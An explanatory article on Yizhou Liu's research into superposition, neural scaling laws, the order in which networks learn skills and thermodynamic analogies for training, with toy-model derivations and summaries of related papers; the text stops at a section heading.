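# Yizhou Liu on superposition, neural scaling laws and the physics of skill learning

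## Who Yizhou Liu is and what the theories try to explain

Yizhou Liu is a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies why large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improve so predictably as developers make them larger and train them for longer. Researchers discovered this pattern, called a neural scaling law, through measurements. Developers have used it to plan training runs since 2020, but there is still no agreed explanation. Liu and several co-authors have proposed one. They build small artificial models of single parts of a language model, use methods from physics to work out how these behave, and check whether real language models behave the same way.

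### Career and papers

According to Liu's website, whose latest news item is from November 2025, Liu is a PhD student in mechanical engineering at MIT, works with the physicist Jeff Gore, and has an undergraduate engineering degree from Tsinghua University. Liu's newest paper, from September 2026, lists Liu under MIT's physics department.

Gore's group is called Physics of Living and Non-Equilibrium Systems, and the living systems it studies have mostly been microbes. The MIT Physics profile *Jeff Gore '99* describes experiments on yeast and bacteria in which whole communities collapse or start to fluctuate chaotically, and mentions the physics of learning in neural networks as a recent interest. Liu has worked on both subjects. In a 2024 paper with Jiliang Hu and Gore, Liu found that an ecosystem's stability depends on the difference in diversity between levels of the food chain rather than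 on its overall diversity.

Before that, Liu worked on quantum physics. *Relating measurement disturbance, information and orthogonality* (Liu and DeBrota, 2021) studies measurements with more possible outcomes than the measured system has dimensions. The mathematical objects that represent the outcomes then cannot all be orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and the paper relates this to how much a measurement reveals and how much it disturbs the system. Liu's prize-winning paper on language models studies a similar kind of crowding. Liu describes the whole body of work as "unified by methodology rather than field boundaries", and thinks that analysis works best on systems with very few parts or with infinitely many.

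These are the main papers on neural networks, with authors in published order. Ziming Liu, first author of two of them, is a different person from Yizhou Liu.

- January 2025: *Physics of Skill Learning*, by Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu, Eric Michaud, Jeff Gore and Max Tegmark, on the order in which a network picks up skills.
- May 2025: *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, by Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu, Gore and Tegmark, on parallels between training and heat.
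- May 2025: *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore, on why wider models do better.
- February 2026: *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu, Cengiz Pehlevan and Gore, on why longer training helps at the rate it does.
- February 2026: *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, by Yizhou Liu, Sara Kangaslahti, Ziming Liu and Gore, on why models with more layers do better. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites it as a paper at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.
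- February 2026: *Superposition Unifies Power-Law Training Dynamics*, by Zixin Jessie Chen, Hao Chen, Yizhou Liu and Gore.
- 2026: *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, an essay by Liu alone that joins the papers on width, depth and training time.
- June 2026: *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper by Liu and Gore.
- September 2026: *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, by Hyunseok Lee, Mihir Basil, Yizhou Liu and Gore, on whether the choice of training algorithm matters.

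NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, lists the superposition paper as an oral presentation on 4 December 2025. According to Liu's website, the paper also received a Best Paper Runner-up Award there.

### What a language model computes, and how to score it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, $m$. Layers then update the vector one after another, and the number of layers is the model's depth, $\ell$. Width and depth determine the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. For large models of the standard design, the Transformer, Liu gives the count as $N \approx 12m^2\ell$, so doubling the depth doubles the count and doubling the width quadruples it.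 A model 4,000 wide and 32 layers deep has about 6 billion parameters.

After the last layer the model computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With only three tokens, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the scores changes the probabilities to about 87%, 12% and 2%. Scaling up the scores thus makes the distribution more peaked, meaning that a few outcomes have most of the probability. But no finite score makes a probability exactly one or zero, and Liu's account of training time depends on this.

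Loss measures the model's prediction error. For each position in a text it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the overall loss is the average over positions. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Even a perfect model cannot bring the average to zero, because language is uncertain. If a sentence could continue in two equally likely ways, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 50%, and the expected loss is still 0.69. The average loss that a perfect model would have over all text is called the irreducible loss, $L_0$, and scaling laws describe how the rest of the loss shrinks.

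This part of the loss shrinks as a power law, $c/x^a$, where $x is a quantity such as model size or the amount of training text. The exponent $a$ sets how fast the term falls, and the coefficient $c$ sets how large it is. Halving the term takes twice as much $x$ when $a = 1$ and eight times as much when $a = 1/3$. On a chart with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope $-a$, and changing $c$ only shifts the line up or down.

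### Six features in three dimensions

A feature is one thing that a model represents, such as a token or a concept, usually as a direction in its internal space. Three dimensions have room for only three directions at right angles. If a model has six features to represent and a width of three, it can keep three and drop the others, or let directions overlap. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore used the same sizes in an illustration in their NeurIPS talk. The table below shows one possible arrangement of each kind, with each direction written as three coordinates.

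| Feature | Three features kept, three dropped | All six kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.53, 0.85) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.53, −0.85) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0.53, 0.85, 0) |
| 4 | none | (0.53, −0.85, 0) |
| 5 | none | (0.85, 0, 0.53) |
| 6 | none | (−0.85, 0, 0.53) |

You can read how active a feature is by multiplying the model's internal vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products. In the middle column, this gives exact readings for features 1 to 3, but the other three are not represented at all. In the right-hand column, if only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1. The other five features each read 0.45 or −0.45 even though they are inactive, a false signal called interference. The six directions are as evenly spread as three dimensions allow, so no other arrangement can bring the largest overlap below 0.45.

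A network can remove some of this interference. If it subtracts 0.45 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, the false signals vanish and the true one remains at 0.55. This fails when several features are active together. With features 1 and 3 both on, feature 5 reads 0.89 though it is off, which is above the threshold. Superposition is therefore useful when only a few of the many features are active at a time. Liu and colleagues believe this is one reason language models use it, since predicting a token takes far fewer tokens than the vocabulary holds.

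The papers distinguish two regimes. In weak superposition, a model represents only about as many features as it has dimensions, normally the most frequent ones, and ignores the rest. In strong superposition, it represents nearly all features, but their directions overlap and interfere with each other. Making the model wider helps in the weak regime because it can represent features it previously ignored, and in the strong regime because the directions overlap less, which reduces interference.

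### The empirical law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss of Transformer language models falls as a power law with model size, dataset size and computation. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, as Liu recounts, and within the year OpenAI had built GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation.

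Liu points out a flaw in the early fits: they implicitly took the irreducible loss to be zero. A curve that levels off towards a floor looks shallower than it is if one forgets the floor, so the exponents were biased. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included the floor in 2022, in work now known by the name of their model, Chinchilla:

$$L = \frac{c_N}{N^{a}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{b}} + L_0$$

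Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The fit gave $a \approx 0.34$, $b \approx 0.28$ and $L_0 \approx 1.69$. These values are not reliable to two decimal places. A later team reconstructed the Chinchilla data and refitted it, and Liu and Gore report that this gave a $b$ of 0.37.

The formula helps developers divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a larger model must be trained on less text. With the original exponents, the loss is lowest when $N$ grows as the 0.45 power of the budget and $D$ as the 0.55 power. Both are close to a square root, which is why the usual advice is to scale model and data together. Even with this split, the reducible loss falls only as the 0.15 power of computation, so halving it takes roughly ninety times as much computation.

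Scaling takes so many resources that it matters whether the exponents could be better, or whether the law might stop holding at some size. The fit alone is not enough to answer either question. Liu compares scaling to building ever larger pyramids, which will not reach the moon however well one knows how to build them. Liu asks why loss follows power laws in $N$ and $D$ at all, and why both exponents are near one third.

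### The usual explanation: power laws in the data

Most theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. For example, Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as how to continue a numbered list or where a line breaks in fixed-width text. In their model, a network either has a given piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used pieces first.

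Suppose the $i$-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1. A network that has learned the first $n$ skills still fails on all the rest, and their combined frequency is

$$\sum_{i>n} \frac{1}{i^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{1}{(\alpha-1)\,n^{\alpha-1}}$$

This is again a power law, with exponent $\alpha - 1$. For $\alpha = 2$, a network with 10 skills fails about 6% of the time and one with 100 skills about 0.6%. If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its parameters, $\alpha$ must be 1.34 to match Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34. The model also explains how particular abilities can appear suddenly while the overall loss declines smoothly, since each skill is learned in one jump and the loss curve sums many such jumps.

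Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. For real language models, they grouped pieces of text that would push the network's parameters in similar directions during training, assuming that such pieces require the same skill. The groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law with about the right exponent. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, and a different way of separating skills could give a different curve.

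Linear models, which cannot use superposition, lead to the same kind of explanation. Liu accepts it for those models but objects that language models are not linear. Liu thinks the exponents come from general properties of how language models work: overlap between features for width, averaging across layers for depth, and softmax for training time. If the exponents come from the frequencies of skills instead, text with a different frequency curve should change them, whereas if Liu is right, it should mostly change the coefficients.

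Some researchers have worked on both kinds of theory. Ziming Liu co-wrote both the quantization model paper and the superposition paper. Yizhou Liu and Gore co-wrote *Physics of Skill Learning*, which they list among the theories in which the data determine the exponent.

### What a toy model can and cannot show

Nearly all of this work uses toy models, small artificial networks and datasets built to isolate one mechanism. Ziming Liu and colleagues defend the practice with the example of a gas, whose behaviour can be described for most purposes by its pressure, volume, temperature and number of atoms, without the position of every atom. They hope that a network with billions of parameters has a similarly short description. It is hard to know which details can safely be dropped. The superposition toy model drops most of them. It has no Transformer layers and does not predict the next token.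 It only compresses a list of features into a few dimensions and then recovers the list.

Such a model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect. If loss falls as a power of width in a network where only overlap between features is at work, even when the feature frequencies follow no power law, then overlap is enough to produce the scaling law. That result would also refute the general claim that scaling laws require power laws in the data, since a single counterexample is enough, even an artificial one.

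The superposition toy model cannot show that the same mechanism is at work in a large language model. The quantization model also produces a falling loss curve, from quite different assumptions, so such a curve is poor evidence for either. Both mechanisms could be operating at once, or the cause could be something that neither toy model contains. Telling them apart requires looking inside real models for something that only one account predicts, such as how much a language model's internal directions overlap and how that overlap changes with width. Liu and colleagues made such measurements and concluded that language models are in strong superposition, but they did not study in detail why. They also acknowledge that they observed and analysed the behaviour of their toy model without rigorously solving it.

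## Controlled experiments on superposition and model width

Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore wanted to vary the amount of superposition in a network while keeping everything else fixed, so they could see how it affects the loss. They adapted a toy model that Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In the best-known results from that paper, the directions of a handful of features form regular arrangements, such as pairs pointing opposite ways. Liu and colleagues used a thousand features and studied how the loss depends on width.

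### The toy model

The network compresses a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature, into $m$ numbers and then recovers the list, in four steps.

1. The input is $x_i = u_i v_i$ for each feature $i$. Here $u_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, so $p_i$ is the feature's frequency, and $v_i$ is a random strength between 0 and 2. Most entries of the list are zero.
2. The network encodes the list as $h = W^T x$. The matrix $W$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and row $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. So $h$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength.
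3. It reconstructs the list as $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$. Multiplying by $W$ takes a reading of every feature, $b$ adds an adjustable offset to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.
4. The loss is the squared error $\sum_i (y_i - x_i)^2$, averaged over many inputs. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce it.

The earlier example of six features in three dimensions is a network of this kind, with every offset set to −0.45.

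The toy model's features correspond to a language model's tokens, and each input corresponds to a passage of text. The toy model includes only the first and last steps of a language model. Its last step uses ReLU and offsets where a language model uses softmax, but Liu and colleagues state that this difference does not change the scaling.

They control superposition through weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under weight decay, a feature keeps its vector only if the vector lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinkage, so rare features lose theirs. Negative weight decay makes the weights grow, so even rare features keep a vector. In the NeurIPS paper, they fixed $n$ at 1,000 and varied the width from 10 to 100 and the decay from −1 to 1. Even the widest network had ten features per dimension. They also tried feature frequencies that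 fall with rank as a power law, exponentially or linearly.

### Weak superposition: the loss comes from ignored features

With enough positive decay, the network represents roughly the $m$ most frequent features and ignores the others. For an ignored feature it can do no better than output a constant. When $p_i$ is small, the best constant is close to zero, and the expected squared error is close to $p_i$ times the average of $v_i^2$, which is 4/3. The loss is therefore proportional to the combined frequency of everything the network ignores:

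$$L \approx \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} p_i$$

If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1 and $n$ far larger than $m$, the sum is the same as in the quantization model and falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. Liu and colleagues summarise the result as "power law in, power law out". Other frequency curves do not give a power law. For example, if frequencies fall in a straight line to zero at rank $n$, the sum is proportional to $(n-m)^2$. With 1,000 features, doubling the width from 50 to 100 lowers the loss by only 10%.

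For $\alpha = 1.5$ the exponent is 0.5, so doubling the width cuts the loss by about 29% if the number of rare features is practically unlimited. With only 1,000 features, going from a width of 50 to 100 cuts the loss by about 38%, because the list of ignored features is finite. A straight line fitted to a logarithmic plot over such a range would be steeper than $\alpha - 1$, so any comparison of the toy results with the formula has to allow for this effect.

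### Strong superposition: the loss comes from overlap

With negative weight decay, the model represents nearly all features, and the error comes from interference between them. If feature $j$ is active with strength $v_j$, it adds $v_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)$ to the reading of feature $i$. The squared error therefore depends on the squared overlap $(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$.

Suppose the directions are random vectors of length 1. You can rotate the coordinates so that $W_i$ points along the first axis. Its overlap with $W_j$ is then the first coordinate of $W_j$. The squares of the $m$ coordinates of $W_j$ add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is $1/m$ on average. The mean squared overlap is therefore $1/m$, and a typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.03 when $m = 1000$.

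The offsets and ReLU remove much of the interference, but they do not change this dependence on width. To filter out false signals, the network needs a threshold proportional to their typical size, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The threshold also lowers the true readings, and the square of the resulting error again falls as $1/m$.

A trained network could in principle arrange its directions better than at random. The Welch bound, a result from signal processing, limits how much better. Adding up the squared overlaps of all pairs of $n$ unit vectors, including each vector with itself, gives at least $n^2/m$. Removing the $n$ overlaps of vectors with themselves and averaging over the remaining $n(n-1)$ pairs gives

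$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the bound on mean squared overlap is 0.0090, compared with 0.0100 for random directions. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, even the best arrangement has a mean squared overlap close to $1/m$, nearly the same as for random directions. This is why the result depends so little on the details of the data.

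An equiangular tight frame is an arrangement that reaches the bound with every pair of vectors overlapping by the same amount. The six directions in the earlier example form one. The bound for $n = 6$ and $m = 3$ is 0.2, and its square root, about 0.45, is the overlap between each pair. Equal overlaps help because the network can remove them all with a single threshold, whereas a few unusually large ones would get through. Liu and colleagues found that training moved many of their networks' vectors towards such arrangements.

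A separate study of Anthropic's toy model fits this picture only loosely. *Spectral Superposition* (2026), by Georgi Ivanov and colleagues, reports 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, widths from 16 to 512 and many levels of sparsity. The researchers calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies, and the fractions added up to approximately the full width. This is true of a tight frame, but also of a network that keeps exactly $m$ features at right angles and drops the rest. The finding therefore shows that these networks use nearly all of their width, but not which regime they are in.

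In the toy experiments with strong superposition, the loss fell approximately as $1/m$ for all three kinds of frequency curve, provided the curves were not too steep, so doubling the width $m$ roughly halved the loss. In the weak regime with $\alpha = 1.5$, halving the loss requires four times the width. For a Transformer of fixed depth, these increases in width mean four and sixteen times as many parameters, respectively.

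Liu and colleagues explain that the $1/m$ scaling of error is compatible with the well-known result that a space can hold exponentially many directions nearly at right angles. The scaling law describes how the average error falls as the width $m$ grows with the features held fixed, and that error halves when the width doubles. The exponential result describes how many features fit if you tolerate a fixed squared overlap $\epsilon$, a number that grows roughly as $e^{m\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is about 22,000 features at a width of 1,000 and nearly 500 million at a width of 2,000, ignoring constant factors.

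### Very uneven frequencies

The $1/m$ rule cannot hold for every frequency curve. If only one feature ever occurs, for example, a network of any width can represent it without error. When feature frequencies follow a strongly skewed power law, the exponent in the toy experiments again depends on the data and is near $2(\alpha-1)$.

An equiangular tight frame in $m$ dimensions can hold at most about $m^2/2$ vectors. Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the network arranges its $m^2/2$ most frequent features almost ideally, and that nearly all the loss comes from the rest. The combined frequency of these remaining features falls as $1/m^{2(\alpha-1)}$, which matches the observed scaling. At $\alpha = 2$, doubling the width would then cut the loss by three quarters.

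They rightly put a question mark beside this formula. In a toy model with 1,000 features, $m^2/2$ exceeds the number of features once the width reaches 45, and the formula then gives zero loss. It can therefore apply at most to the narrower half of the networks they trained. Nobody has solved this regime mathematically, but it may matter little for ordinary text, since token frequencies follow a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1, well within the flat range.

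A second difficulty, which Liu and colleagues point out, is that theories without superposition can also give the $1/m$ scaling in the flat range. If many neurons do the same job and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the average squared error falls as one over the number of neurons. The loss curve looks the same even though the model has more neurons than the task needs, which is the opposite of superposition.

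### Which regime a network reaches by itself

Setting weight decay to −1 helps show what strong superposition does, but not when a network would reach it without being forced to. Lihao Guo, Liu and Gore studied this question in *Emergent phases of superposition* by varying the width and the data instead. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time.

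Narrow networks split these identical features into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with vectors close to zero. As the width increased, more features moved into the first group, and above a critical width the network represented all of them. The loss fell slowly below the critical width and approximately as $1/m$ above it.

Guo, Liu and Gore explain the transition by comparing two costs. Ignoring a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it causes interference, which is worse when more features are active and better when the network is wider. If $E$ is the average number of active features, the two costs are comparable when the width is around

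$$m^* \sim E \ln\frac{n}{E}$$

For 50 active features out of 10,000, this gives a critical width of 265, up to a constant factor. Well above the critical width, the loss grows roughly as the square of $E$, the number of features active at once, so halving $E$ would reduce the loss about as much as making the network four times as wide.

These results change the earlier picture in two ways. First, strong superposition is not automatic, even when all features are equally useful. Second, weak superposition with exactly $m$ features at right angles is never the best solution for sparse, independent features. A network can always add another feature by pointing it opposite to an existing one. This helps whenever the new feature is active and hurts only when both are active, which is much rarer. Even the narrow networks in *Emergent phases of superposition* represented more features than they had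 dimensions. Something like weight decay is needed to keep a network at exactly $m$ features.

The paper also tests moderately uneven frequencies. These raise the critical width, because rare features are the last to get a vector, and lower the loss, because frequent features take up more of the space and are subject to less interference. The simple random-vector calculation does not capture the second effect, since it depends only on the average frequency. This effect is consistent with Liu and Gore's view that feature frequencies mainly change the coefficient of the width term. But the paper does not cover steep frequency curves or most kinds of correlation between features, and features in real text are correlated.

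### Efficiency against interpretability

In the NeurIPS paper, Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore suggest that encouraging superposition could make models more efficient, since a small network could then represent more. Their example is nGPT, a Transformer design from Nvidia. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, nGPT forces internal vectors onto a sphere of radius 1. In the toy model, an ignored feature has a vector of length near zero, so a network whose vectors must all have length 1 cannot ignore any feature. However, nGPT differs from a standard Transformer in several other ways, so superposition may not be the reason for its good performance. If language models are already in strong superposition, more of it could be expected to lower the coefficient but leave the exponent at 1.

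Superposition may also speed up training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report up to a tenfold speedup in a toy network that learns to match another network's outputs.

The NeurIPS paper "Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" concedes that encouraging superposition may make models harder to interpret mechanistically and to keep safe. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a network computes by examining its internal numbers. Safety researchers hope to use it to check what a model is doing without relying on what the model writes. The Decoder also concludes that the more the concepts overlap, the harder it is to trace what happens inside the model.

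The theory gives some reason to think that the problem is manageable, because superposition is useful to a network only if its later parts can still read the features. How easily the features can be recovered depends on the method. If two features point in opposite directions along a single line and are rarely active together, ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any purely linear reading misses at least half of the variation in each. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. A single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features. Methods that search for a sparse explanation need a width proportional to the number itself, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the widths are about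 2,500 and 265 dimensions, ignoring constants.

The second figure equals the critical width calculated above because the two formulas have the same form. In the toy model, full representation therefore becomes worthwhile at about the width where the features become readable. This is encouraging for interpretability, but the calculations assume that whoever is reading the features already knows all their directions. Nobody knows them all in a language model, and finding them is most of the work.

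The most widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. The aim is to reverse the kind of compression seen in the toy model. Related tools called transcoders imitate the computation of part of a layer, and other methods split up the trained weights. Shi and colleagues find that such tools have been useful for particular jobs, including detecting a concept and steering a model's behaviour, but they also describe serious weaknesses. A sparse autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature of the model into several. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points also scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the model uses those directions.

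Toy models can help here because their true features are known. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a way to measure superposition with sparse autoencoders and checks it on Anthropic's toy model against a simple calculation, the sum of the squared lengths of all feature vectors divided by the number of dimensions. For the six unit vectors in three dimensions, this gives 2. No such check exists for a language model, because nobody can list its features in advance.

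*Emergent phases of superposition* raises the possibility of indirectly estimating how many features natural language has and how many are active at once, since the loss and the critical width depend on both. An estimate would give interpretability researchers a rough number of features to look for. The paper does not attempt one, and it leaves testing the theory in language models with sparse autoencoders to later work.

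Liu's superposition model was also not built to address how overlapping features take part in computation, and better tools for reading features would not close this gap. A language model both stores features and computes new ones from them at every layer. Shi and colleagues review results showing that, for some families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them, so computing with features is a separate problem from storing them.

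### Liu's published views on safety

Liu has published very little about AI risk and governance. The most direct statement is the concession about interpretability, a brief remark in a paper about scaling. In the *Trilogy* essay, Liu hopes the work will help with "efficient and interpretable LLMs", and Liu and Gore end their position paper with a similar hope. Neither text explains how to achieve both, although the NeurIPS paper suggests that one way of making models more efficient could make them harder to interpret.

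*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) and *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* follow the format of the International Conference on Machine Learning, which asks for a statement on the impact of the work. Both have the same statement, which says that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Many machine-learning papers use this standard wording, so it reveals little about what Liu thinks of the risks.

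## Toy models of how training proceeds

The superposition model compares networks that have finished training. Liu has also co-written several papers on how training proceeds, covering which skills a network learns first, how large each training step should be, and why the loss falls so slowly. The earlier papers explain the pace of training by how often each skill occurs, and the later ones by the softmax function.

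### Skills learned one after another

*Physics of Skill Learning* begins with an experiment in which Ziming Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two sparse parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. In each task, the input is a string of bits, and the network must learn which few bits matter and whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn. One would expect it to take ten times as long, because its gradient (the signal that training uses to adjust the parameters) is ten times weaker. The network improved rapidly on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the more frequent one. The researchers call this the Domino effect, and they built three models of it, each simpler than the last.

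The Geometry model keeps the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and simplifies almost everything else. Each skill $i$ has a frequency $p_i$ and a direction $t_i$ in the space of the network's parameters $\theta$. The skill level $s_i$ is the distance that the parameters have moved in this direction from their starting point $\theta_0$:

$$s_i = (\theta - \theta_0)\cdot t_i, \qquad L = \sum_i p_i\,(1 - s_i)^2$$

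Whether the Domino effect appears depends on the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, and the time it needs to learn a rare skill grows as $1/p_i$. SignGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves every parameter by the same amount. When two skills are at right angles, it takes about twice as long to learn the second as the first, however rare the second is. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, falls in between.

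The rare skill is delayed because the sign of the summed gradient sets the direction of each step. If the frequent skill contributes +9 to a parameter's gradient and the rare skill −1, the sum is positive, so the parameter moves a full step in the direction that suits the frequent skill. The rare skill determines the sign, and gets full steps too, only once the frequent skill is nearly learned and its contribution drops below 1.

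The Resource model drops the parameters and keeps only the unlearned part of each skill, $u_i = 1 - s_i$:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning speed and $N_0$ represents wasted effort, which increases with noise. The denominator is the same for every skill, so it changes the speed of learning but not the order. If two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and there is no waste, the network has learned 23% of the second skill by the time it has learned 90% of the first. It reaches 90% of the second in 1.7 times the time it took to reach 90% of the first, compared with nine times under SGD.

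The Resource model matches the Geometry model's learning curves well, but only after fitting $N_0$ to them. It can also describe skills that build on one another. In one experiment, a network learned the parities of two pairs of bits and, right afterwards, the parity of all four bits. When the researchers replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network learned the new task much later. A Domino effect can therefore come from dependence between skills as well as from unequal frequencies.

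The Domino model is the extreme case, with no waste and each skill far more frequent than the next. The network learns one skill at a time, each in the same time $t_0$, so $n$ skills take $n t_0$. The model leaves out partial learning and any interference between skills, but it makes it easy to see what a modular network would gain. In these models, the learning speed is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters available to a skill. If each of 100 skills gets its own hundredth of the network, the network learns each skill ten times more slowly but learns them all in parallel. The total time falls from $100 t_0$ to $10 t_0$, or in general from $n t_0$ to $\sqrt{n}\, t_0$.

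Ziming Liu and colleagues tested this on networks trained to square two numbers, the second of which was zero 99% of the time. In almost all of 100 runs, an ordinary network took at least twice as long to learn to square the second number as the first. A network split into two separate halves usually learned both in about the same time. They acknowledge as a limitation that nobody knows how to divide language into skills in advance.

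The Geometry model produces a scaling law like Chinchilla's when there are more skills than parameters, which forces the skills' directions to overlap. With 1,000 skills whose frequencies fall as $1/i$, the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters with an exponent of about 0.34, the same as in the Chinchilla fit. The Domino and quantization models both predict an exponent of zero for these frequencies. The Geometry model's exponent comes from simulations rather than a derivation, and it changes with the frequency curve, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems.

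The models also suggested ways to speed up training. Rare skills have high losses for longer, so the researchers trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, with extra weight on the tokens it predicted worst. This helped most when done for the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps. Continuing for longer helped less or slowed training, perhaps because some hard tokens are only noise. In a second test, small networks were trained to add numbers modulo 59. Without weight decay, networks trained with SignGD reached about 90% accuracy on unseen sums in 10,000 steps, while those trained with Adam stayed near zero. Neither result shows that the skill models are right, since giving more weight to hard examples is an older idea with other justifications.

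### Training as cooling

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* leaves skills aside and models the shape of the loss. Earlier work had compared the loss of a language model to a river valley, with steep sides and a gently descending floor. Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu, Gore and Tegmark reduced this to two variables:

$$L(x, y) = c(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a(y)\,x^2$$

The position along the river is $y$, the distance from the middle is $x$, and $a$ is the steepness of the sides. Training works on random batches of text, so every gradient contains noise, of size $\sigma$. With learning rate $\eta$, each step of SGD shrinks $x$ by a factor of $1 - \eta a$ and adds a random kick of size $\eta\sigma$. The two effects balance when the variance of $x$ is about $\eta\sigma^2/2a$. Multiplying by $a/2$ gives the average extra loss from bouncing between the sides:

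$$\text{extra loss} \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4}$$

The steepness cancels out. Likewise, every vibration in a warm gas has the same average energy however stiff the spring, and that energy is proportional to temperature, so the learning rate corresponds to temperature. Entropy, up to constants, is minus the logarithm of the steepness. The same bouncing raises the loss more where the valley is narrower, which pushes the parameters back towards wider parts. The paper calls this effect an entropic force.

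Developers usually hold the learning rate steady for most of training and lower it at the end. A high rate gives faster progress along the river but more bouncing. The paper works out which rate reduces the bouncing most at each step, and recommends

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta/2}{1 + t/t_h}, \qquad t_h = \frac{2}{a\eta}$$

The learning rate should drop to half at once and then fall roughly as $1/t$. The variance after the next step is a quadratic function of the rate. Keeping the old rate leaves the variance unchanged, and so does a rate of zero, which freezes everything. The variance is therefore lowest midway between them, at half the old rate.

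The team tested the schedule on an artificial loss with 10,000 identical directions. The theory predicted that an initial factor of 0.5 and a $t_h$ of 10 steps would be best, and a search over both values confirmed this. When the directions differed in steepness, the flatter ones needed a slower decay, so no single $t_h$ was right for all of them.

Their main experiments on GPT-2 small used a cosine-shaped decay instead, so they tested the theory's components rather than its schedule. Unless the final learning rate $\eta$ was too small, the final loss was close to $3.145 + 110\,\eta$. At $\eta = 0.0006$, bouncing would account for 0.066 of the loss. The lowest loss came at a final rate of about 0.00005 rather than zero, which fits the prediction that lowering the rate too fast leaves some bouncing in place.

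The comparison with temperature is useful because it leads to a new schedule and predicts a straight line that could have failed to appear. The entropic force is also a real prediction, but the experiments found little sign of it. The other parallels mostly rename things. The paper's first law, that the loss is the sum of a river part and a valley part, is an assumption built into the formula. Its second law, that bouncing does not fall below the level set by the current learning rate, follows from the same equation as the schedule. The authors also discuss one place where the analogy breaks down. The learning rate sets both the temperature and the speed of cooling, which are separate in a gas.

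In the search for an entropic force, runs with constant learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012 had nearly the same loss when their learning rates, summed over training steps, were equal. This sum is called dynamic time, $\tau$, and the later one-third theory uses it in place of the number of steps.

### Why the loss might fall as the cube root of time

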